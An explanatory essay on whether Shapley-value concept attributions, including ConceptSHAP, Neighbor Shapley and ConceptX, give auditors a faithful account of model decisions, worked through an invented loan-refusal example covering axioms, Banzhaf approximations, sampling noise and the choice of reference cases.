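# Do Shapley concept attributions give overseers a faithful account of model decisions?

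## What is a Shapley attribution, and what would make it faithful?

A Shapley attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among the pieces of information that went into it. Each piece gets a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between that output and the output for some reference case. The rule for calculating them comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members. If the pieces of information are properties that a person can name, such as "heavy debt" or "the user is a woman", they are concepts, and the result is a Shapley concept attribution.

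Lists of this kind appeal to overseers, meaning anyone who must judge whether a model decided for acceptable reasons, such as auditors, regulators, safety teams and officials who review single decisions. An overseer who sees a large share beside "neighbourhood" in a loan refusal will be inclined to conclude that the model refused the loan partly because of where the applicant lives. Whether this is right depends on how the share was calculated and on what the overseer means by "because".

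### Dividing one score among three concepts

Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1. One applicant has heavy debt (D), a record of late payments (L) and an address in a certain neighbourhood (P), and scores 0.90. Without any of these three facts, the score would have been 0.10, which leaves a difference of 0.80 to explain.

To divide it, one must know how the model scores the applicant when only some of the facts are in play. A coalition is a set of concepts that count as present while the others count as absent, and the value function v(S) gives the model's score for each coalition S. Three concepts form eight coalitions. In this invented example the scores are:

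| Concepts present | Score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| D | 0.30 |
| L | 0.20 |
| P | 0.10 |
| D and L | 0.60 |
| D and P | 0.50 |
| L and P | 0.20 |
| D, L and P | 0.90 |

The loan example takes the eight numbers as given. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the value of the full coalition is the model's prediction, but the method has to supply the values of all the smaller coalitions. Most models cannot run on a blank entry, so whoever builds v must choose what to put in place of an absent concept, commonly values from other applicants. The example also assumes that somebody has found a way to express the application in concepts.

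A concept's contribution to the score depends on which other concepts are already present. The neighbourhood adds nothing without heavy debt, 0.20 when debt is the only other concept, and 0.30 when debt and late payments are both present. As a result, two obvious ways of dividing the 0.80 produce shares that don't add up to it. Crediting each concept with what it adds on its own gives debt 0.20, late payments 0.10 and the neighbourhood nothing, for a total of 0.30. Crediting each concept with how much the score falls when only that concept is removed from the full set gives debt 0.70, late payments 0.40 and the neighbourhood 0.30, for a total of 1.40.

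Shapley's answer was to average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, has the players of a game arrive in a random order, every order being equally likely, and pays each player the expected value of what that player adds on arrival. With concepts as the players, there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | D adds | L adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, P | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
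| D, P, L | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| L, D, P | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| L, P, D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| P, D, L | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| P, L, D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.133 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, because every order leads from the empty coalition to the full one. The averages therefore add up to 0.80 as well, apart from rounding. The general formula for the share of concept i is

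$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all n concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The bracket holds what concept i adds to the coalition S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can arrive in |S|! orders, the concepts after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether. For the neighbourhood the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for debt alone, 1/6 for late payments alone and 1/3 for the two together. Its share is therefore (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × 0.30), or 0.133.

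Shapley tried the rule on a toy market in gloves. One trader owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and only a matched pair sells, for a dollar. The rule gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. Under pure competition, the owners of the right gloves would get nothing. The rule gives them a share because each could complete a pair if the other had not yet arrived. A concept's share also depends on hypothetical cases. The model scored this applicant once, with all three facts present, and the other seven scores are for cases that an analyst constructed.

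### Why this rule

The case for averaging over orders rests on a theorem. Once v is fixed, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any coalition gets a share of zero.
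- Linearity: if a bank combines the scores of two models in a weighted sum, each concept's share in the combined score is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two.

Shapley published the rule in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Later researchers applied it to regression analysis and then to explaining single predictions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought six existing explanation methods under one formula and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is also the name of their software.

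The axioms come in several versions. Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives Shapley's original three, one of which covers both efficiency and dummy. Lundberg and Lee use a different set of three. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency under another name, and "missingness" gives no share to anything absent from the input. "Consistency" requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall. They also show how to estimate the shares by a weighted regression on a limited number of coalitions. Some shortcut of this kind is needed because the number of coalitions doubles with each added concept, and thirty concepts make more than a billion.

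The uniqueness theorem gives only limited support for preferring Shapley shares. Kumar and colleagues observe that for any two of symmetry, dummy and additivity (the summing part of linearity), another rule satisfies both and violates the third. An overseer who sees no particular reason to want one of the axioms therefore can't use the theorem to justify preferring these shares. The theorem also applies only once someone has chosen v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several methods that all invoke the theorem but give very different results for the same model, because each builds v differently. Nor do any of the axioms refer to the reasons for a decision. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard axioms of this sort as meaningful sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation.

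### What an overseer may want to conclude

Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers rarely state which conclusions an explanation supports. People come to explanations with different questions. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, a developer which features the model could do without. No single explanation, they argue, answers all of these. In the loan case an overseer might want to assert any of the following:

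- The model used the neighbourhood.
- The model did not use some other concept, say the applicant's sex.
- The decision would have differed without the neighbourhood.
- The neighbourhood pushed the score up.
- Debt, late payments and neighbourhood were all the reasons.
- The model was aiming to keep out people from that neighbourhood.

The claim that the model uses the neighbourhood is true if changing the neighbourhood, with everything else held fixed, changes the score in even one situation. The loan table contains two such situations. A share can be non-zero only if adding the concept changes v somewhere, so the neighbourhood's share of 0.133 supports the claim, provided that v changes only when the model itself responds to the neighbourhood. Some ways of filling in absent concepts violate that condition.

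A claim that a model doesn't use a concept is far more demanding, since it covers every situation. The dummy axiom guarantees that a concept that never changes v gets zero, but a concept that raises the score by 0.20 in half the orders and lowers it by 0.20 in the other half also gets zero. People still infer non-use from a zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

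Even "use" may not have one clear meaning. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, in a population where normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will correct the blood pressure reading for age. If only the recorded age changes, the prediction changes, so the model uses age. But two patients of different ages who each have a normal reading for their age get the same prediction, so in another sense age makes no difference. An auditor who sees a sizeable attribution to age cannot tell from it whether the model treats age as a sign of disease or is correcting for it. The concept effect, which is the change in the model's behaviour when one concept changes and nothing else does, is at least well defined and measurable.

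Removing the neighbourhood from the full coalition lowers the applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.60. That would change the decision at a bank that refuses applicants above 0.70, but not at one that refuses applicants above 0.50. The neighbourhood's share is 0.133 at both banks, so the share alone doesn't determine whether the decision would have been different without the neighbourhood.

The claim about direction is true here because the neighbourhood never lowers the score in any of the six orders. An overseer needs the table of orders to see this, because the share is an average, and a positive average can hide negative contributions. A further problem with features that vary by degree, such as income, is that a positive attribution does not in general imply that more of the feature would raise the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues show. They treat a user's question as a hypothesis about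 the model, such as "the output rises with this feature", and ask whether the attribution helps to distinguish it from a rival hypothesis. This is a good habit for overseers too, if only because it makes them state the claim explicitly.

The shares add up to the whole 0.80, but they would add up to the total for any list of concepts, so efficiency doesn't show that the list is complete. Suppose the model also reads the applicant's age, which isn't on the list. The three shares still sum exactly to the difference between the full and the empty coalition, whatever age contributed to either score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a language model built so that the score of each output word splits into contributions from concepts plus an explicit remainder that no concept accounts for. This is more transparent than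 a standard Shapley attribution, which has no term for the remainder.

The shares give the least support to the claim about the model's aim. They depend only on the eight values of v, so two models with the same eight values get the same shares, whatever their developers trained them to do. Haufe and colleagues make a related point about hiring. A model that puts weight on a protected attribute may be using it as a guide to job performance, or it may be using it to remove an irrelevant signal from another variable, and we need knowledge of the data to tell which.

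### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. "Depended on" can mean any of the claims above, so faithfulness has to be judged against a particular claim. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) start from the intuition that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, but they found no consistent formal definition in the literature. They found a workable idea in research on heat maps, which mark the words of a text by their supposed importance. A heat map is a claim about which words matter more, and one can test it by erasing the highest-ranked words and checking whether the prediction changes.

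Madsen and colleagues turn this idea into a definition with two conditions. Under "agreement", the attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone intervenes on the model. Under "validity", the intervention must put the model in a state that its training prepared it for, because otherwise the result may only reflect how the model extrapolates. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) take a similar approach in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They treat the measured effects of interventions inside a language model as the ground truth and score attributions against it.

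Whether a Shapley attribution is faithful can't be answered without specifying what it should be faithful to. In the loan example, an overseer who reads the neighbourhood's share as a forecast of what happens when the neighbourhood alone drops out would expect a fall of 0.133. The actual fall is 0.30, so the forecast is off by 0.167. For debt, the same reading is off by 0.267. As averages over the six orders, however, the shares are exactly right, because Shapley defined them that way.

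Both the labels and the numbers in a concept attribution can mislead. Madsen and colleagues imagine an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution may perfectly predict the effect of changing that variable and still mislead readers about what the model responded to. Madsen and colleagues call correctness about the variable "causal faithfulness" and correctness about its description "semantic faithfulness."

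Plausibility differs from faithfulness in that it measures how convincing people find an explanation. A loan officer would probably find it natural to rank debt first, late payments second and the neighbourhood last, even if a random number generator had produced that ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst situation may be one where the explanation is convincing but wrong.

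Showing that people perform better with an explanation also doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content-word maps more persuasive, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though neither kind of map shows how the model reached its answers.

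Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always reveal a mismatch between the two, and if one mismatch were disqualifying, every method would fail. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and over which inputs. This graded standard suits a developer looking for bugs, who can use a ranking that is right most of the time, but it works less well for a regulator who wants to certify that a model never uses an applicant's sex, because one missed case would make that claim false.

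## How is credit given to concepts instead of raw inputs?

The loan example began with a list of concepts and a score for every coalition, but real models come with neither. An image classifier takes in pixels, and a language model takes in fragments of text. To compute a share for "striped fur" or "the user is a woman", we must first decide what the players are, what it means for one to be absent, and which number v should return. Published methods differ on all three, so their shares measure different things.

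### Directions inside a network

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConceptSHAP, which treats directions in a neural network's internal activity as the players. At each layer, the network represents each part of an input (such as a patch of an image or ten consecutive words of a review) as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept is a direction in that space, and the further a part lies in that direction, the more of the concept it contains. The method measures this with an inner product, sets values below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest. The results for all parts of an input x and all concepts in a set C are the input's concept scores, s_C(x).

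An algorithm finds the concepts, so nobody has to name them in advance. It searches for directions whose scores predict the correct labels well, and it favours directions that are far from one another and each close to a cluster of similar parts in the training data. A person then looks at the parts nearest to each direction and names it.

To judge a set of concepts, Yeh and colleagues discard everything in the layer except the concept scores. They train a small network g to turn the scores back into a full layer of activity, feed the result to h, the remaining layers of the original model, and count how often the answer matches the correct label. The completeness score of the set is

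$$\eta(C)=\frac{\sup_g \Pr\bigl[y=h(g(s_C(x)))\bigr]-a_r}{\Pr\bigl[y=f(x)\bigr]-a_r}$$

where y is the correct label, f is the whole model, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and "sup" means that g is the best translator available. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover all of the model's accuracy. On film reviews, where the model was right 90% of the time, four concepts reached 0.97. If guessing gets half the reviews right, the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%.

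ConceptSHAP uses η as its value function v and divides it among the concepts using Shapley's formula. A concept is absent when g doesn't receive its scores, so nobody has to edit an input. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that shows why the whole range of coalitions matters. It answers "yes" when an odd number of m independent coin-flip concepts are true. Knowing all but one is no better than guessing, so η stays at 0 until the last concept is added and then jumps to 1. Each concept comes last in 1/m of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/m.

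These shares explain accuracy over a dataset, so an overseer can't read them as reasons for a single decision. If ConceptSHAP gave "heavy debt" a share of 0.30 in the bank's model, the figure would be the same for an applicant with no debts. A per-class version restricts the calculation to cases with a particular correct label, but it still describes a group of cases. In a classifier of fifty animal species, for instance, a direction that matched grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

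The shares also don't show which way a concept moves the output. In the film reviews, a concept around words such as "worst" and "awful" got 0.280, and one around "excellent" and "perfectly" got 0.141. Both are positive because both concepts help to sort the reviews. An exact share can never be negative, since the best g can always ignore a concept that doesn't help. The size of a share is also a poor guide to how much a concept changes the output. The largest share, 0.306, went to a concept around "not" and "doesn't", but when Yeh and colleagues appended phrases from each group to reviews, the "awful" phrases lowered the model's average score much further. They suspect that the milder concept gets its share from weakly negative reviews that the stronger one misses.

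The more serious difficulty for an overseer is that η measures what one can predict from a concept, which may not be what the model uses. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) analyze this for one yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible answers. They first replace the correct label with the model's own prediction, because whether an applicant eventually repaid has no bearing on whether their profession, for example, influenced the decision. The main term of the completeness score then depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together.

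Suppose that half of the bank's applicants live in the neighbourhood, and that the model refuses 80% of them and 40% of everyone else. Someone who knows only the address can guess the decision correctly 70% of the time, so the value of the term is 70%. The value would be the same if the model ignored the address and used only debts, as long as heavy debt was common enough in that neighbourhood to produce the same refusal rates. Feng and colleagues therefore class completeness as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for predicting the output. The translator g adds to the problem because it can turn information that h would have ignored into activity that h responds to. So a positive ConceptSHAP share doesn't even establish that the model used the concept.

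Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, object that class-level methods give "steering wheel" the same importance in every picture of a car, including those that show no steering wheel. In their alternative, Neighbor Shapley, the players are segments of one image. The method cuts each image into segments at three sizes and sorts similar segments from the same class into about twenty concepts. It removes a segment by blanking it out, and v is how much blanking out a set of segments lowers the model's raw score for the class. A concept's importance in an image is the sum of its segments' shares. The front window was the most important concept in one photograph of a jeep, with 0.49, but the body of the car was the most important in another photograph that didn't show the window. Neighbor Shapley is much closer to what a reviewer of single decisions needs, since every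 number comes from running the original model on edited copies of the image.

### Words in a prompt

Language models raise the same questions in another form because they output text instead of a score. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) proposes ConceptX, a family of methods in which a concept is a word of the prompt. Software picks out the content words, such as nouns and verbs, and looks them up in ConceptNet, a public database of about eight million terms and the relations between them. The method treats words with more connections in ConceptNet as richer in meaning. Usually all the content words become players.

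This is a narrow notion of a concept. In the prompt "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." the word "woman" is a player, which suits an audit for gender bias. But in a prompt about the loan applicant, "late" and "payments" would be separate players, and a fact that the whole text implies but no single word expresses could not be a player. Function words such as "not" always stay in place and never get credit, a limitation that Amara and colleagues acknowledge.

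ConceptX can make a word absent in three ways. It can delete the word, which often leaves a broken sentence. It can use another language model, GPT-4o mini, to find a neutral replacement that fits the grammar, such as "individual" for "leader". Or it can take an antonym from ConceptNet, using a random word if there is none. The choice matters because it changes what the original prompt is compared with. Replacing "brave" with "timid" measures the effect of reversing the meaning, which is a larger change than removing the word. Neutral replacements are also hard to get right. Among the examples that Amara and colleagues print, the neutral replacement for "happening" is "occurring", which leaves the concept in the prompt, and the one for "uninhibited" is "restricted", which is also listed as its antonym.

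For each coalition S the language model writes a response r(S), and v compares it with a target text t:

$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(E(r(S)),\,E(t)\bigr)$$

Here E is a small separate model that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point the same way, which they tend to do when the texts have similar meanings. If the target is the response to the full prompt, a word's score reflects how much the word helps keep the response the same. The target can also be a reference text, such as a deliberately stereotyped answer, or a single aspect, such as "woman" or "harmful". The score then reflects how much the word moves the response towards that text or aspect.

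Whichever target the analyst chooses, v measures how similar two texts are, while an overseer usually cares about a decision. Letters refusing and granting a loan may share most of their wording, so the similarity might barely change when the decision flips, yet change a lot when only the tone differs.

### Does ConceptX compute Shapley values?

Amara and colleagues present ConceptX as built on a Shapley framework. Its formula comes from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which applied it to single tokens, the word fragments that language models process. ConceptX samples coalitions and collects a response for each. For a given concept, it averages v over the sampled coalitions that contain the concept, subtracts the average over those that don't, and normalises the results.

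*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) shows that such a difference of averages estimates the Banzhaf value, an older rule from the study of voting power, if the coalitions are drawn uniformly at random. The paper is about the value of individual training examples, but the mathematics is the same for concepts. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of what a concept adds to each coalition of the others, whereas the Shapley value uses weights that depend on the coalition's size. The paper also shows that no other way of drawing the coalitions makes the difference estimate the Shapley value. ConceptX scores are therefore not Shapley values, even with unlimited sampling.

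In the loan example, the four coalitions with heavy debt have an average score of 0.575 and the four without it average 0.150, so the Banzhaf value of heavy debt is the difference, 0.425. Late payments get 0.225 and the neighbourhood 0.125. The Shapley shares were 0.433, 0.233 and 0.133, so the ranking is the same and the numbers are close. However, the Banzhaf values add up to 0.775, which is less than the 0.80 to be explained. They satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity, but not efficiency. Reporting them is fine if they are labelled as Banzhaf values. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which studies how irrelevant numbers in a prompt sway a model's estimates, reports exact Banzhaf values for four fields of the prompt, labels them as such, and warns that they do not in general satisfy efficiency.

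ConceptX also samples coalitions unevenly. It always includes the coalitions that lack exactly one concept and adds random ones as the budget allows. If the budget is too small to add any, the published procedure uses only the coalitions that lack one concept. In the loan example, these are debt with late payments (0.60), debt with the neighbourhood (0.50) and late payments with the neighbourhood (0.20). Heavy debt then gets the average score of the two coalitions that include it minus the score of the one that doesn't, or (0.60 + 0.50)/2 − 0.20 = 0.35. By the same calculation, late payments get −0.10 and the neighbourhood gets −0.25, although neither ever lowers the applicant's score.

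The negative signs are an artefact of the formula. With only these coalitions, the results before normalisation always sum to zero, so some must be negative unless all are zero. The ranking is still informative, because it matches how far the score falls when each concept alone is missing. This problem therefore matters little to someone who uses ConceptX to find the most influential word in a prompt, as Amara and colleagues do to steer models away from harmful answers. It could badly mislead an auditor who reads the size or sign of a concept's score as a Shapley share.

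### Bottlenecks, sparse autoencoders and probes

Other parts of a model can also be players. Feng and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models as models in which named concepts form part of the hidden representation. A bank could build one whose first stage estimates "heavy debt" and "late payments" from the application documents and whose second stage computes the refusal score from those estimates. An analyst makes a concept absent by replacing its estimate with a reference value, and v is the model's real output. The second stage receives only the concept estimates, so the shares describe how the model actually gets from the concepts to its decision.

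Most large models have no such bottleneck, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply candidate concepts for them. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at any one time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. To make a feature absent, the analyst sets its activity to zero or to a typical value before passing the sum back to the model.

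Analysts often use something other than the model's output as the value function v. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activity, and use its score as v. If the probe is linear, a feature's share is just its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its activity and the reference average. With any probe, though, the shares explain the probe's score rather than the model's decision. For example, a probe on the bank's model might predict refusals from a "neighbourhood" feature because that feature is usually active for people in debt, even though the model's later layers don't use it.

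*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which words of a source document led a language model to write a particular word. It makes a similar trade to avoid running the model on many partial documents. Its v records whether a vote among the most similar passages in the document would predict the same word. A fast algorithm gives exact Shapley values for voting rules of this kind, but they describe the language model only to the extent that the vote behaves like it.

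### What the calculation costs

A set of m concepts has 2^m coalitions, so the 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues had for their animal pictures after removing duplicates produce about nine quadrillion. The computation needed for each coalition also varies by method. ConceptSHAP, as defined, requires finding the best translator g for each coalition, while ConceptX requires a complete response from a language model. Amara and colleagues estimate that leaving out function words halves the computing time, but the growth remains exponential. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) add that reasoning models make the problem harder because every call includes the model's lengthy intermediate reasoning.

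In practice, most Shapley shares are estimates. The most direct estimator draws random orders of arrival and averages what each concept adds. For the neighbourhood in the loan example, a hundred random orders give a typical error of about 0.014, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. The contributions within each order add up to 0.80, so the estimates do too, however few orders one draws. For example, averaging only the first two rows of the loan table gives 0.20 for debt, 0.35 for late payments and 0.25 for the neighbourhood. The total is right but the ranking is wrong, so an overseer can't take a correct total as a sign that the sampling was adequate.

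Other estimators don't even guarantee that the shares add up to the correct total. Yeh and colleagues estimated their shares with the regression method from Lundberg and Lee's SHAP. Their four film-review shares add up to 0.901, but efficiency requires them to add up to the completeness score, 0.97. They don't explain the gap, which is odd given that four concepts form only sixteen coalitions.

The difference of averages in ConceptX can also vary widely from sample to sample. According to *Kernel Banzhaf*, a 2024 paper on estimating Banzhaf values, this is because the scores are usually much larger than the differences between neighbouring coalitions. In the loan table, the scores with the neighbourhood present range from 0.10 to 0.90, so their average depends heavily on which ones are sampled. When pairs of coalitions differ only in the neighbourhood, the differences between their scores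 all lie between 0 and 0.30.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how many coalitions their method needs. Adding a few random coalitions to those that leave out a single token could add noise without much gain, and accuracy clearly improved only once the sample reached about 40% of all coalitions. For a prompt with twenty players, that would take about 420,000 responses. Neighbor Shapley reduces the sampling by assuming that a segment interacts only with segments that touch it or belong to the same concept, and it samples just five of these neighbours, once.

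Shortcuts of this kind are reasonable for ranking concepts. They are harder to defend when an auditor needs numerical attribution values, because the error depends on how strongly the omitted players interact, and the auditor can't tell that from the sample.

### When the model's answers are random

So far v(S) has been a fixed number, but language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses and v(S) can change from one call to the next. Naudot and colleagues examined how this affects the axioms in four implementations of the calculation. The plain version calls the model every time it needs a coalition's value, even if it has used that coalition before. The cached version calls the model once per coalition and stores the answer. The sliding-window version varies only a few neighbouring concepts in the list at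 a time, keeps all the others present, and averages each concept's results over the windows that contain it. The leave-one-out version removes each concept once from the full prompt.

| Version | Calls for ten concepts | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Cached | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three | about 64 | no | no | yes |
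| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The plain version loses efficiency because intermediate scores no longer cancel. In the order debt, late payments, neighbourhood, debt adds 0.30 − 0.10 and late payments add 0.60 − 0.30. If the second call for "debt alone" returns 0.34 instead of 0.30, late payments add only 0.26, and the row sums to 0.76 instead of 0.80.

A sliding window breaks efficiency and symmetry even when the model is perfectly consistent. With a window of two and the concepts listed in the order debt, late payments, neighbourhood, their shares in the loan example are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.25, which add up to 1.10. If the analyst lists neighbourhood second for the same applicant and model, its share drops to 0.20 and the share for late payments rises to 0.35.

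The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy are conditional, as Naudot and colleagues state explicitly. For example, a concept's share is zero if adding it never changes the observed score. With random responses, that condition almost never holds. Suppose the bank's model ignores one of three concepts, and each score carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ignored concept's share should be zero, but it will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Caching doesn't help, since the coalitions with and without the concept are different prompts, each stored with its own random error. The axioms then hold only for that set of stored responses, and a second run would produce a different set. Naudot and colleagues note that users may get a distorted impression of a model that is less random than the one they deal with. Always choosing the most probable next word,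 as Amara and colleagues did in most of their tests, has a similar drawback if the deployed system samples its words.

Naudot and colleagues also tested the versions on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1-mini for the most likely disease. As the number of symptoms grew, the cached shares agreed most steadily with the plain ones, the leave-one-out shares fluctuated, and the shares from a window of three fell in between. Between four and ten symptoms, the running time of the plain and cached versions grew exponentially, while that of the other two grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. The test was small and used a single model, and the plain version, against which the others were compared, is itself noisy.

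Randomness also weakens the case for preferring Shapley's weights to Banzhaf's. With ten concepts, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/10 to the comparison that starts from an empty prompt, while the Banzhaf value gives it 1/512. One erratic response to a nearly empty prompt can therefore shift a Shapley share noticeably. Wang and Jia valued twenty training images in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. Between runs, the rankings by Shapley value had an average rank correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.86 for the rankings by Banzhaf value. Noise in training may not behave like noise in a language model's responses, but the argument from the weights applies to both.

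The obvious remedy is to call the model several times for each coalition and average the scores. Naudot and colleagues note that this makes the shares more stable but doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new responses each time it needs a coalition. Storing and reusing the averages does restore it. With ten concepts and ten responses per coalition, explaining one answer this way takes 10,240 calls, as many as the plain version.

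## How much does the answer depend on the reference cases?

Even if the model is perfectly consistent and the analyst can run every coalition, the shares still depend on the cases that supply values for absent concepts, known as the reference distribution. In the loan example, the empty coalition scored 0.10 and the applicant scored 0.90, and the shares divided the difference. They therefore explain why the applicant scored 0.90 rather than 0.10. Comparing the applicant with a different person can produce different shares, even if that person also scores 0.10.

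### One reference case or many

Sundararajan and Najmi define two ways of filling the gaps. Let f be the model, x the case to explain and r a reference case. Their Baseline Shapley method uses a single reference case, or baseline:

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,r_{N\setminus S})$$

The model receives the applicant's values for the concepts in S and the reference case's values for all the others. Random Baseline Shapley draws r from a distribution R and averages the outputs:

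$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\bigl[f(x_S;\,r_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Both value functions are interventional, so they fill in absent concepts without regard to which concepts are present. A conditional value function would fill them in only with values that occur alongside the present concepts.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that the random-baseline shares are the average of the single-baseline shares over the reference cases. These averaged shares add up to the model's output minus its average output over the references. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average output may be one that no real case receives. If a bank's model scored half its applicants near 0.05 and the other half near 0.95, the shares would explain why someone scored 0.90 rather than 0.50, a score that no applicant receives.

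The uniqueness theorem doesn't help choose a reference, since every reference produces its own v. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a stronger theorem whose conditions apply to the model itself, and Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets them. But that method takes the baseline as an input, so the theorem holds for every baseline. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, add that no way of combining the coalition values can correct a poorly chosen v.

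### Comparing the applicant with neighbours

The original loan scores fit a reference applicant who has no heavy debt or late payments and lives in another neighbourhood. Now suppose that every reference applicant lives in the applicant's own neighbourhood, again without heavy debt or late payments. Making the neighbourhood "absent" then replaces it with the same neighbourhood, so the model sees it in every coalition:

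| Concepts present | Score, reference lives elsewhere | Score, reference is a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D and L | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| D and P | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L and P | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D, L and P | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Debt now adds 0.40 if it arrives before late payments and 0.70 if it arrives after them, so its share is the average, 0.55. Late payments add 0.10 or 0.40, for a share of 0.25. The neighbourhood gets 0, down from 0.133. The total is still 0.80 and the model hasn't changed.

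Both sets of shares are correct. Where the applicant lives helps explain why they scored higher than a debt-free person in another part of town, but not why they scored higher than a debt-free person in the same neighbourhood. An overseer who took the zero to mean that the model ignores the neighbourhood would be wrong, since the same applicant would score only 0.60 elsewhere. Most of the neighbourhood's effect is now counted in the share for debt, because heavy debt adds 0.40 to an applicant's score in this neighbourhood but only 0.20 outside it.

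If only some of the reference applicants live in the neighbourhood, its share falls between 0 and 0.133. If nine in ten live there, the share is a tenth of 0.133, or about 0.013. A lender could therefore report a tiny share for the address just because most of its customers live in one area.

A zero is therefore much weaker evidence than a non-zero share. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model never responds to gets zero under every reference distribution of this kind, so a non-zero share, if computed exactly, shows that the model uses the feature, whichever reference produced it. Before drawing conclusions from a zero, an overseer should check whether the reference cases differ from the applicant on that feature at all.

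Sometimes a zero of this kind is deliberate. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may be best served by a baseline that matches them on everything they can't change, such as their age, so that all the credit goes to things they can change. This is sensible for someone who wants to reapply next year, but the same baseline would hide age discrimination from a regulator.

### Baselines for prompts and internal features

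For prompts, the choice between deleting a word, replacing it with a neutral word and replacing it with an antonym is a choice of reference case. Amara and colleagues include antonyms because nobody can say exactly what counts as neutral, whereas a lexical database gives the same antonym every time. In the prompt "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO.", deleting "woman" means comparing the original response with the response to an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing "woman" with "person" means comparing it with the response when sex is unstated, and using "man" means comparing it with the response when the prompt specifies a man.

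An audit for sex discrimination needs to compare a woman with a man. If a model assumes users are men unless told otherwise, the word "man" in a prompt that begins "You are a man" would get a share of zero when compared with "person", even though a woman would receive a different answer. Using only "person" as the reference repeats the mistake of comparing the loan applicant only with neighbours.

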